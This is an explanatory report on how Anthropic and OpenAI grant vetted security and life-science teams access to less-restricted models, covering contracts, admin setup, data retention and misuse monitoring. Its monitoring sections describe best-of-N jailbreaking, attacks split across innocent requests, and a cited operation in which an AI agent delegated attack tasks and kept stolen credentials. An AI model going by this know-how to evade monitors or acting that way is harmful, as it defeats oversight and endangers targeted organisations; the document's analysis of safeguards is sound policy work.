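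An administrator must submit the organisation's application, which is made once, through the API or ChatGPT settings. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security expertise, its planned work and the workspace it will use. A large contract does not guarantee access. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red, although OpenAI says a few have access as an exception.

OpenAI does not list the evidence it accepts for Daybreak Red the way Anthropic does for Red Team Access. The eight-month-old testing firm could check its eligibility under Anthropic's rules before applying, but it would have to apply to OpenAI to find out whether its age mattered. OpenAI's approach may help an unusual applicant who fits none of Anthropic's categories, but it also makes a refusal harder to predict or understand.

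Cost need not rule out smaller organisations. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for people who protect essential services. After attacks on water systems, OpenAI had earlier offered US states and water utilities up to $1 million in free API credits, Daybreak access and technical help, Help Net Security reported.

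An organisation can also benefit from these models without getting access itself. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme in which approved companies, such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and PwC, use the models to find and fix flaws for their customers. The partner keeps control of the model, and the customer doesn't use it directly. For a hospital with no red team, this is a better fit than applying for Daybreak Red.

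### The terms an organisation accepts

Organisations that join OpenAI's programme agree to extra terms, the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum. The information in their application must be true, and they must tell OpenAI in writing if it changes. For example, a firm that cited its two certified testers in its application should report it if one of them leaves. False or outdated information counts as a serious breach of the contract.

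OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, demand further documents, or impose new conditions when it decides "in its sole discretion" that this is necessary. Anthropic's corresponding statement is narrower because it refers to activity that violates its policies.

The addendum also makes the customer responsible for everything that happens through its approved accounts and API keys. If someone uses them in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer has to cover OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs, without the usual limits on its own liability. On a plain reading, the customer's liability could extend to an attack by someone who stole one of its keys. A large bank can absorb that risk, but a three-person testing firm should ask its insurer before an administrator accepts the terms.

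In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling Daybreak Blue members that it would use sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security professionals objected that OpenAI could use their work to train models that compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent misuse. The original notice had mentioned safeguards as one example of how OpenAI would improve its models, so the members' broader reading was reasonable.

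### Identity documents

Both companies use Persona to check identity documents. Anthropic accepts physical passports, driving licences and national identity cards from most countries. It rejects photocopies, digital licences, employee badges and temporary paper IDs. It may also ask for a live selfie. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation must show their own ID and provide the organisation's legal name, address and registration number.

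Anthropic sets the rules for how Persona uses the images and how long it keeps them. Anthropic says it does not copy the images to its own systems, train models on identity data or share that data for marketing, though it may have to disclose the data in response to a valid legal demand. Its help page gives no retention period and refers users to the privacy policy. Anthropic is the data controller, the company legally responsible for the data, so an applicant in the EU can ask it directly for a copy.

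OpenAI verifies individuals using a photo of a government-issued ID. After an organisation submits the form, OpenAI runs a short check to verify the identity of the person applying and basic information about the business.

These checks can be awkward for security researchers who publish under a pseudonym, because Anthropic wants the name on any evidence to match the name it is verifying. These researchers may not be able to use their reports without revealing who is behind the pseudonym. For Defense Access, they can leave the reports out and rely on the identity check and a description of their work.

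## Applying for less-restricted biology access

A biologist who keeps running into safeguards has fewer options than a security professional, because the biology programmes mostly admit organisations. Anthropic has one route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it opened in September 2026. OpenAI has several, which differ in the models they cover and the kind of work they support.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

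After Anthropic updated Fable 5 in August, researchers in biology and chemistry still had to use the weaker Opus models instead, according to the company's *Expanding support for scientists*, published later that month. By then, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was developing with the US government.

The programme now gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, this is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, so members have fewer requests blocked but don't get a more intelligent model. The difference is small for some research. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. A laboratory that mainly needs help with data analysis and code may therefore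 gain little from applying.

Protein designers, however, may benefit more from looser safeguards than from a newer model. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, only slightly above the 82.6% that the older Opus 5.5 scored with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic gives no score for Fable 5.2 on this test. It is unclear whether the programme also loosens the safeguards on Opus 5.5, because Anthropic lists several models for approved security teams but names only Mythos 5.2 for life scientists.

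Secondary reports describe two kinds of grant:

| | Standard grant | High-risk grant |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | A whole team | One project |
| Renewal | Every year | Every six months |
| Safeguards | Not removed | Removed |

Anthropic's page on Mythos 5.2 doesn't mention these grants, so applicants should confirm the terms before planning a project around them. A team with a standard grant should still be blocked less often than it would be on Fable, because Anthropic designed the safeguards on its Mythos models to support life sciences work. The high-risk grant has a shorter renewal period, so a three-year project would need five renewals. A refusal halfway through could leave the team without a tool it had built its methods around.

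Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains how API customers apply. An administrator or owner of the organisation's account applies through the Verification Portal, which shows the programmes open to that organisation. The head of a laboratory often has neither role and will need help from the university's IT department. After approval, the administrator still has to assign the grant to a workspace before anyone can use it. Some programmes limit the number of members. If an organisation exceeds the limit, every workspace with the grant loses access until the number comes back down, so a laboratory should count its visiting students before it applies.

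### Declared purposes and later monitoring

When a team applies for a grant, it tells Anthropic who its members are and what they are working on. Anthropic can then let more requests through and look for misuse afterwards by comparing what the team asks with what it said it would do. Questions about how a virus avoids the immune system would be unremarkable from a gene therapy group but harder to explain from a team that had applied to study drought resistance in wheat.

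This kind of monitoring depends on stored conversations. By default, customers using Mythos models must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data held by the customer, so that monitoring would be compatible with zero data retention. Until then, eligible members of the cybersecurity programme who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists, so a drug company that never lets suppliers store its research data may have to wait for the new system.

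Monitoring requests after the model has answered them suits biology in one respect, because a single request often looks innocent and the direction of the work becomes clear only over a series of them. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes one case in which the company intervened. If a member misuses the model, Anthropic can close the account and report the person, but they will still have whatever the model wrote. A company that blocks fewer requests therefore relies more on having admitted the right people, which is a good reason to remove safeguards for one named project at a time, even though this makes more work for honest researchers.

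### OpenAI's four routes

| Route | Intended applicants | What it provides | How to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Selected institutions with an OpenAI service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Through an account representative |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work | Online form |
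| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing frontier life science research, and selected US government and allied partners | A model built for life science research | Separate access request |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Qualified teams worldwide that are building defences against biological threats | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind and help with launching a product | Application for sponsorship |

The special access programme is the oldest of these. OpenAI reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls and its planned work. For approved institutions, OpenAI's models can provide more information on dual-use subjects, but they still block anything associated with weapons. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

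Trusted Access for Biology Research is easier to apply for. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants don't need an existing contract or an OpenAI organisation ID. OpenAI checks the applicant's identity, connection to the organisation and authority to apply on its behalf. The proposed research must also fit the organisation's mission, as it would at a university immunology department but not at a marketing agency.

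OpenAI's list of approved uses is broad. It includes biomedical research, the development of vaccines, drugs and diagnostics, public health, genomics, laboratory support, biosafety, supervised teaching, and investigating life science companies before an investment. But an organisation may use its access only for activities described in its own approved application. If it describes one experiment too narrowly, its next experiment might not be covered, even though both are on the general list.

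GPT-Rosalind is for organisations that find the mainline models insufficient. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extends access to government teams working on public health and biodefence, and introduces the sponsorship programme for developers. Suitable projects include detecting outbreaks early, modelling how a disease spreads, and screening. OpenAI invites universities, non-profits, mission-driven companies and other qualified research teams anywhere in the world to apply.

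The partners OpenAI describes are large and well known. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how AI could help its scientists find better candidates for medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use GPT-Rosalind to speed up the screening of mutant enzymes, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations works on faster vaccine development. Small teams can apply, but these examples don't show how they would fare. OpenAI wants the programme to lead to products and interventions, so a laboratory doing basic research would fit one of the other routes better.

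### What an OpenAI applicant signs

Applicants for Trusted Access for Biology Research accept an addendum to their contract with OpenAI. Much of it matches the addendum for cybersecurity customers, including the rule that giving false or outdated information is a serious breach of contract. The breach applies to the customer's whole agreement with OpenAI, so if a university buys ChatGPT for every student, a careless answer from one laboratory could put the whole university's access at risk.

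The form also has a checklist on how the organisation supervises its own people. It covers policies and reporting channels for misconduct, such as a way to raise concerns anonymously. It also covers controls against insiders who might abuse their access, including regular reviews of who has it, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who watches for such threats and oversees use of the programme. Applicants tick the statements that apply to them, but OpenAI doesn't explain on the form whether leaving one blank rules them out. A five-person company may have to write policies that a university probably already has.

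The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, and about any violation of the terms. Suppose a doctoral student lends a login to a friend in another department on Friday evening, and the head of the lab hears about it the next morning. Waiting for the university's legal office to open on Monday would break the agreement, even if the friend only asked about cell cultures. The lab needs to decide in advance who will send the notice.

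As in the cybersecurity programme, the organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs if misuse of its credentials leads to a third-party claim. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally make this promise. Some public universities in the US may qualify, because state law often restricts the indemnities they can give, but private universities and start-ups won't.

The person who submits the form declares that they have authority to sign and have obtained all internal approvals, so at most universities the contracts office should sign rather than the scientist who wants access. OpenAI can later change the terms by posting a new version on the same web page, and continued use counts as acceptance, so somebody at the university has to keep checking that page.

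### The managed access framework

These programmes can be compared with recommendations from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that developers first grade how much a tool could help someone cause harm. Anyone should be able to download a tool at the lowest risk level. At levels 2, 3 and 4, the developer should verify users' identities and check that they have a legitimate reason to use the tool.

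How strict these checks are also depends on what the user receives. A developer can publish a model's code, its training data or its weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Code alone isn't a working model, but someone who also has the data can train an equivalent model if they can afford the computing power. Someone with the code and weights already has a working model. They can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't recall it. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and offers access through an API, it can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello therefore allow lighter checks for API access, equivalent to those for a less risky tool.

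Some developers of specialised biology tools already give different users different levels of access. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, through its servers, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.

Anthropic and OpenAI follow the framework most closely in keeping control of their models. Members of their programmes send requests to the company's model and never receive the weights, so the company can monitor how members use the model and withdraw access. Both companies also check who the applicant is and what the work is for before they loosen any restrictions.

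Risk is harder to grade for general-purpose models. Carter and Butchello's framework covers tools trained on biological data, whereas Claude and the main GPT models can both explain photosynthesis to a schoolchild and answer questions about dangerous viruses. A single risk level for such a model would be too strict for the first task or too lax for the second. According to secondary reports, Anthropic grades the project instead of the model under its two grants. OpenAI partly grades the model, with one route for its mainline models and another for GPT-Rosalind, which is much closer to the tools in the framework.

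The companies fall short on equal access. Carter and Butchello want criteria that let anyone with a legitimate use qualify, "even under diverse circumstances". OpenAI's special access programme excludes institutions without a service agreement, however safe their research. New customers can sign the addendum for Trusted Access for Biology Research, which, like a service agreement, gives OpenAI some knowledge of the institution and a way to enforce its rules. Requiring applicants to belong to an organisation also excludes competent people who don't. Anthropic is more flexible in cybersecurity, where members can use paid individual plans, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards*.

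The framework also calls for transparent criteria that developers apply consistently. OpenAI lists the subjects it considers, such as biosafety controls, but doesn't state the standard an applicant must meet. Anthropic gives biologists much less guidance than penetration testers. It tells testers in detail which certificates and reports it accepts, but on its Mythos 5.2 page it says only that it vets life science organisations.

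The companies could reply that a frontier model deserves stricter checks than the framework's allowance for APIs suggests. Keeping the weights on a server protects the model, but users can still copy dangerous answers. There is also no evidence yet that the framework's checks keep malicious users out. The framework draws on six interviews about existing access schemes, interviews with 15 further people and a workshop in September 2025. It is a considered expert proposal, which developers are expected to adapt as they learn what works.

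### A university laboratory

Suppose nine people in a university laboratory are studying which immune pathways detect adeno-associated virus, the carrier used in many gene therapies. Some patients react strongly to the carrier, which can harm them or make the treatment less effective. Fable keeps sending the group's questions to an Opus model because they concern a virus.

The standard grant appears to fit, because the whole group works on the same subject and is studying how cells respond to an existing carrier without enhancing the virus. If one member later wanted to redesign the virus's outer shell so that antibodies no longer recognised it, that project would probably need the high-risk grant, but the rest of the group could stay on the standard one. The redesign could help patients who are immune to the current carrier, but a similar change could help a dangerous virus escape immunity.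 Anthropic may separate the two grants differently, so the group should mention any such plans when it applies.

The description of the work could read:

> Our group of nine studies how human cells detect the adeno-associated virus vectors used in gene therapy. We want to find out which immune pathways respond to a vector and why some patients react more strongly than others. We would use Claude to analyse gene activity data, review published research and plan experiments on cultured cells. Our vectors cannot reproduce by themselves. We do not work with dangerous pathogens, and this project does not involve changing a virus to avoid the immune system. Our university's biosafety committee has approved the work [reference number]. [Name] supervises the group, and our publications are at [link].

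This description gives a reviewer what they need to judge the risk: the virus, whether it can spread, what the group will do to it and what Claude will do for them. It leaves out the gene the therapy delivers, the vector's sequence, the pathway the group suspects and the company funding the research. None of these would help the reviewer much, and any of them could matter for a patent. A vaguer description, such as "immunology research", would protect the group's ideas just as well but would give Anthropic no reason to loosen its restrictions.

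The group can't leave out a detail just because it is valuable if it also affects the risk. For the redesigned shell, the application would have to disclose the aim, but it could still omit the exact changes:

> We will test changes to the vector's outer shell that are meant to reduce recognition by existing antibodies. We will make these changes only in vectors that cannot reproduce, and will not apply them to any virus that causes disease.

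The university's technology transfer office should read the application before the group submits it, and may prefer to file a patent first. The office should also consider the prompts the group will send after approval, which will probably contain far more of its unpublished work than the application does. Anthropic will keep them for at least 30 days under the default arrangement. Anthropic doesn't train its models on data from Team and Enterprise plans by default, but the university may have promised a commercial partner that nobody else would store the data.

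The group also has to choose the right account. Anthropic offers small academic groups a discounted plan, with free standard seats for one year. But the University of Maryland's *Claude Team for Scientists* warns its engineers that a laboratory's workspace under this plan is a separate organisation from the engineering school's Claude account. Anthropic issues each grant to one organisation, so a grant on the school's account may not cover people working in the laboratory's workspace. Before moving to the discounted plan, the group should ask Anthropic whether that plan is eligible for the verification programme.

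If the same group preferred OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research would be the natural choice, since the work is biomedical research and needs no specialised model. The group could reuse most of the description, but should define the subject a little more broadly, for example as "immune responses to viral vectors used in gene therapy", so that it covers the next experiment on a different vector. The contracts office would have to sign, and the group would need someone responsible for the 24-hour notices.

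### A biologist without an institution

Suppose one of the nine leaves the university and continues the research independently. She can still use ordinary Claude models, including Opus, which answers many of the questions that Fable doesn't, and she can predict protein structures with the hosted version of AlphaFold 3. These tools may be enough for reading, data analysis and much of the planning.

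If she won credits from Anthropic's AI for Science programme, she could use the same models more, but with the same safeguards. The programme offers up to $50,000 in credits per project and doesn't provide non-public models. Any researcher can apply, but Anthropic considers whether the team is attached to a research institution when it judges applications.

A formal collaboration is more promising. Her old laboratory could give her a visiting position, list her as a member and describe her part of the work in its next application. It should not share a login with her, because under OpenAI's terms the laboratory would have to report that as unauthorised access, and it could lose its own approval.

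If her work has a clear use against epidemics, she could look for partners and apply to Rosalind Biodefense as a research team. Her study of gene therapy carriers probably wouldn't qualify, but a tool that used her methods to compare immune responses to new vaccines might. Registering her own company would be a weaker plan. She could name it on OpenAI's form, but the reviewers would have little to verify if it had no staff, publications or biosafety record.

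## Running less-restricted access inside an organisation

Approval for a trusted access programme often has no effect until an administrator acts on it. In Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, the administrator usually has to choose which users get the looser safeguards, turn on that access in the right place and make sure those users follow the programme's security rules. The organisation also has to accept some monitoring, which may conflict with its promises to keep clients' data private.

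### Switching on access

The steps depend on how the organisation uses Claude, according to Anthropic:

| Product | What the administrator does |
|---|---|
| Team plan | Nothing, because every user gets Defense Access automatically |
| Enterprise plan | Adds the grant to a custom role and chooses the groups that have it |
| Claude Console (API) | Assigns the grant to a workspace other than the default one |
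| Claude Platform on AWS or Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry | Turns on the tier for the linked account in the Verification Portal |
| Google Cloud Agent Platform | Does the same for each project, then accepts a safety addendum and turns on data sharing with Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Needs an exemption from data retention before applying |

Administrators can easily miss a step. On the Enterprise plan, built-in roles don't carry the grant, so an approved tester who still has one will keep running into blocks. In the Console, a workspace stays inactive until it meets every requirement, which the administrator can check in a count such as "1 of 2 workspaces active". Customers of cloud providers get Mythos models about five business days after approval, and those with a committed contract must also complete a form and accept an offer.

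Anthropic advises administrators to treat each grant like any other privileged access and keep different tiers in separate workspaces, roles or cloud accounts. Penetration testers would get Red Team Access, while the rest of the security team and developers who regularly do security work would get Defense Access. Most other employees need no grant.

Administrators also have to keep customer traffic away from the looser safeguards. For example, a software company that uses one Console workspace to test its own code and another to run a customer chatbot can assign the grant to the first workspace only. A Team plan can't divide access this way, so a company on that plan shouldn't serve customers from the same organisation unless Anthropic has approved the service.

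### Logins, devices and keys

Each tier has its own security rules, and the table shows how those for Defense Access change on 15 December 2026.

| | Defense Access now | Defense Access from 15 December | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | Phishing-resistant multi-factor | The same, plus single sign-on |
| API keys | Must expire within seven days | Not allowed | Turned off | Turned off |
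| Devices | No stated rule | No stated rule | Controlled by the organisation | The same, with central management and malware protection |
| Other rules | None stated | None stated | Company-domain accounts, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | The same as Red Team Access |

With ordinary multi-factor login, a user may type in a code from a phone, which a fake login page can steal. Phishing-resistant methods, such as physical security keys, work only on the genuine website. The ban on API keys addresses a similar risk, because an API key works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic instead recommends Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's existing identity system and receives a credential that soon expires.

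Before 15 December, an administrator with Defense Access should find every script that still uses an API key, including those that run only monthly. Otherwise the workspace may become inactive on the day the rule changes.

Anthropic gives two different rules about keys for the higher tiers. In its application checklist, it asks for keys that the organisation replaces at least every seven days, but in its setup instructions, it says Red Team Access and Specialized Access need keys turned off. A red team should plan to work without keys, since its workspace might not activate if they are turned on.

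### One administrator too many

Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25, while Defense Access has no default limit. Organisations can add people to the two higher tiers without reapplying, but only from the team they named in their application. In the Console, every organisation administrator takes up a seat, even if they do no testing. A company with 12 administrators would have 13 seats left for specialists under Specialized Access.

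Suppose an insurance company has 71 testers with Red Team Access across three workspaces, plus four administrators who do no testing, so it uses exactly 75 seats. If the company makes someone in finance an administrator so that she can download invoices, it will have 76 users, and all three workspaces will lose access.

The testers would probably see ordinary safety blocks and might spend hours reporting false positives. They are in the right workspace and their work fits their tier, so the usual checks wouldn't explain the problem. An automated test could also stop halfway through. The fix is to check the seat count in the Console and remove one person, preferably by giving the finance colleague a narrower role.

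The rule gives organisations a strong reason to respect the limit, but it punishes 71 people for a decision they had no part in. Refusing access to the 76th user would protect the limit just as well. Until Anthropic changes the rule, a company should leave a few seats empty and make sure everyone who can appoint administrators knows the rule. It could also put its red team in a separate Claude organisation with only two or three administrators, which would need its own application.

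### Work for clients and products

Approval for the programme covers an organisation's own code, products and systems. To use the access for clients, the organisation has to register each service or product separately in the Verification Portal, name a security contact and a company officer who signs off, and accept an additional contract. Serving clients without this additional approval breaks the programme's terms, and Anthropic can remove the organisation.

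The rules depend on how directly the client can use the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client only finished work they have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use software built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts constrained products only for defensive work under Defense Access, and only with data retention on. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model.

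For example, Tarn Security, the small testing firm that qualified for Red Team Access with a single CVE credit, is providing a managed service if a tester uses Claude to find a flaw in a client's network, confirms it by hand and writes the report. The firm is no longer providing a managed service if the tester pastes Claude's answers into a chat channel that the client can read.

Suppose Tarn also wants to sell a tool that checks customers' code every night and sends them a severity rating with standard advice. This could qualify as a constrained product. Adding a chat box for follow-up questions would disqualify it, and so would forwarding Claude's explanation of each flaw word for word. Tarn couldn't sell an automatic penetration-testing tool under these rules, because that work belongs to Red Team Access.

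Privacy can also be an obstacle. Under the programme, an organisation's exemption from data retention covers only its internal work. A testing firm therefore can't rely on its own exemption when it works for clients, even if it has promised them that no outside company will store their data.

### Why monitoring requires stored data

Under zero data retention, automated systems can check each request only as it arrives, although Anthropic still stores its safety classifiers' results. Those systems can therefore miss an attack split into harmless-looking requests. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A defender might ask the same questions,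 but they are more suspicious together than separately.

Some attacks are hard to notice from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Someone using a stolen login may ask for the same kind of thing as the real user. Agents make the problem worse because they can work for long periods and pass tasks to one another. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

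Monitoring therefore needs some record of earlier requests, but the company that sells the model doesn't have to be the one that holds it.

### From 30-day retention to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

By early April 2026, Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it required every customer to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. The change affected organisations that had zero data retention, since Anthropic already kept the data of most others. Administrators could limit the effect by turning on retention only in workspaces that used the new models.

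By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the data retention rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", as Channel Insider reported. The rule did prove unpopular, and companies including Microsoft restricted their internal use of the models, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. For a bank or law firm, paperwork was often as much of a problem as trust. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that adding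 Anthropic as a company that stores sensitive data meant notifying customers and rewriting contracts. It also points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" but never showed that the period had to be 30 days.

In September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it designed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a moving window of recent traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. They send any alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate.

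Customers can choose the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separately, so a company could keep its own data but still let Anthropic's staff look at alerts. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. The customer also has to pay people to deal with the alerts.

Each alert is a Safety Case, which a security team can load into the software it already uses to track incidents. The case contains no prompts or answers, so it can be shared with that software without copying the conversation, Pogorelec notes. According to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the team then looks up the flagged transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic.

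EFS has been in public beta since 23 November 2026, and only eligible organisations can join. It works on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. In September, Anthropic also promised support for Claude Enterprise, but Pogorelec doesn't list it among the beta's platforms. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* says that completing the request form doesn't guarantee access.

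Organisations waiting for EFS may be able to use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this as a temporary arrangement that the company can change or withdraw. Security teams in the Cyber Verification Program should confirm that they can use the beta before relying on it, because the programme's page still says that members can store their own data only once EFS is generally available. Teams on Bedrock face the same uncertainty because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme requires by default.

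### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed a similar system on 19 August, about two weeks before Anthropic announced EFS. The two companies' systems now have much in common, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI's as a contrast to Anthropic's 30-day rule. The table assumes that an EFS customer has turned on all three options.

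| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Who runs the detection | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments | OpenAI |
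| Who investigates alerts | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |

The main difference is what the AI company learns directly. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity, but not the conversation, and can use this information to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and, if it disagrees with OpenAI's decision, can choose to share the relevant conversation in an appeal.

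This protects privacy until something goes wrong. If a hospital's security team is studying a real piece of ransomware and the system raises a severe alert, OpenAI sees only that someone has apparently been developing malware. To prove that the work was defensive, the hospital may have to hand over files that mention patients or reveal weaknesses in its network. The hospital should decide in advance who can approve such a disclosure and how to remove confidential details. The problem has no simple technical solution, and *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on private infrastructure, lists appeals among the open challenges.

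OpenAI reserves the right to replace zero data retention with weaker privacy terms for particular customers and models, if it tells the customer in writing. Under Private Retention, it stores conversations in encrypted form but excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it can impose when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read conversations that its classifiers flag. An organisation that has promised its clients zero retention should therefore plan for the possibility of losing it.

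### Can customers be trusted to review their own alerts?

Under both systems, the people who investigate an alert may work for the organisation that caused it. A customer that discovers its own misuse could ignore the alert or describe the activity as authorised testing.

How serious this is depends on who is misusing the model. If someone steals an employee's login, the customer is the victim and has good reason to investigate. Its staff can also recognise legitimate work more easily than Anthropic's can, because they know which tests the company has authorised, while an outside reviewer may see only the text of an exploit. A large bank can probably investigate a dishonest employee too, because its investigators don't report to that person.

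The objection is much stronger for a small firm. If the owner of a three-person testing company attacks a target without permission, the same owner may receive the Safety Case and report that the client had agreed to the test. The safeguards that check each request would still apply, but they are looser for approved testers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how it would verify the owner's report. Under OpenAI's system, the owner couldn't hide the alert but could still lie about what caused it.

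Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, considers the design of OpenAI's system workable but hard to verify, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He argues that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

Banks are a useful comparison because they have long had to monitor their customers' accounts for money laundering. They know these customers better than any regulator does, but monitoring costs money and can drive away profitable business. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States after leaving most of its transactions unmonitored for years. Regulators inspect banks as well as relying on their reports.

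AI companies could do something similar without reading every conversation. They could compare how often different customers dismiss alerts, and ask an independent auditor who is allowed to see the data to check a random sample. They could also require reviewers to be independent of the teams they review, which would prevent the three-person firm from reviewing itself.

EFS improves monitoring of customers that currently have zero data retention, because it adds a way to detect patterns across sessions. For customers under 30-day retention, it makes monitoring worse by removing Anthropic's own reviewers. Most people with the loosest safeguards are in the second group, so Anthropic has good reason to require outside checks before offering them fully automated review.

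### What AI companies could learn from health data

Health researchers have worked for longer with sensitive material that its owner won't hand over. A trusted research environment is a controlled computing system in which approved people can analyse patient records but can't download them. In OpenSAFELY, which covers records from English general practices, researchers write their code using dummy data. The system runs the code on the real records, and trained staff check the results before the researchers can publish them.

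Many of these environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that statisticians at the UK's Office for National Statistics developed in the early 2000s. It tests whether the projects, people, settings, data and outputs are safe. AI access programmes do well on some of these tests and poorly on others.

A health data committee normally approves each study and its purpose. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme approves the organisation and its general work, and leaves individual tests to the customer. An in-house red team must still confirm that someone with authority approves each test. OpenAI's biology programme is closer to the health model, because an organisation may use its access only for the activities in its approved application.

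Access programmes for sensitive data and for restricted AI both check identity and affiliation. British researchers who want access to sensitive official data usually also have to take a course on handling it and pass a test. Anthropic accepts security certifications as evidence for Red Team Access, but these mainly show that someone knows how to break into a system. A short course on the programme's limits and on what to do with a dangerous answer would cover what the certifications leave out.

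The largest difference is in **settings**. A researcher in a trusted research environment can't take the records home. Anthropic's rules on devices and networks make theft harder, but Claude's answers still arrive on the tester's own computer, where the tester can copy them.

Health organisations protect research data by removing names and sharing only the details a study needs. With AI, much of the danger comes from what the model can do, so the closest equivalent is to give each team the lowest tier of access that covers its work. Anthropic follows this principle in advising that Specialized Access be reserved for people whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access.

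In health research, a checker makes sure that a table doesn't reveal an individual patient, which could happen if only two people in a town have a certain disease. Classifiers can stop a dangerous AI answer before it reaches the user, but nobody then decides which answers may leave the organisation. With a similar check on AI outputs, the organisation could release a report that describes a software flaw while keeping the working exploit inside.

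The access programmes for security teams and biologists don't appear to use such environments. The closest example is for people who assess the models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work in a secure on-site environment under rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

A trusted research environment would suit a few projects in Specialized Access. A team that tests power grids could let Claude attack a copy of a control system on an isolated network. The team would then take out only the findings and proposed repairs, after a second person had checked them. The same arrangement would be far too slow for a hospital trying to remove an active intruder from its network.

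## Access for researchers who test the models themselves

Some people trigger safeguards in order to study them. A safety researcher might ask a model for dangerous instructions in thirty languages to test whether it refuses in all of them. The researcher has no use for the instructions, but the account looks like a persistent attacker's to an automated system.

The programmes for security teams and biologists don't solve this problem. A penetration tester wants the safeguard turned off, but a researcher measuring the safeguard needs it to stay on, and needs the company not to suspend the account for triggering it several hundred times. Other researchers want to know what a model could do without its safeguards, so they need a version that the public never gets.

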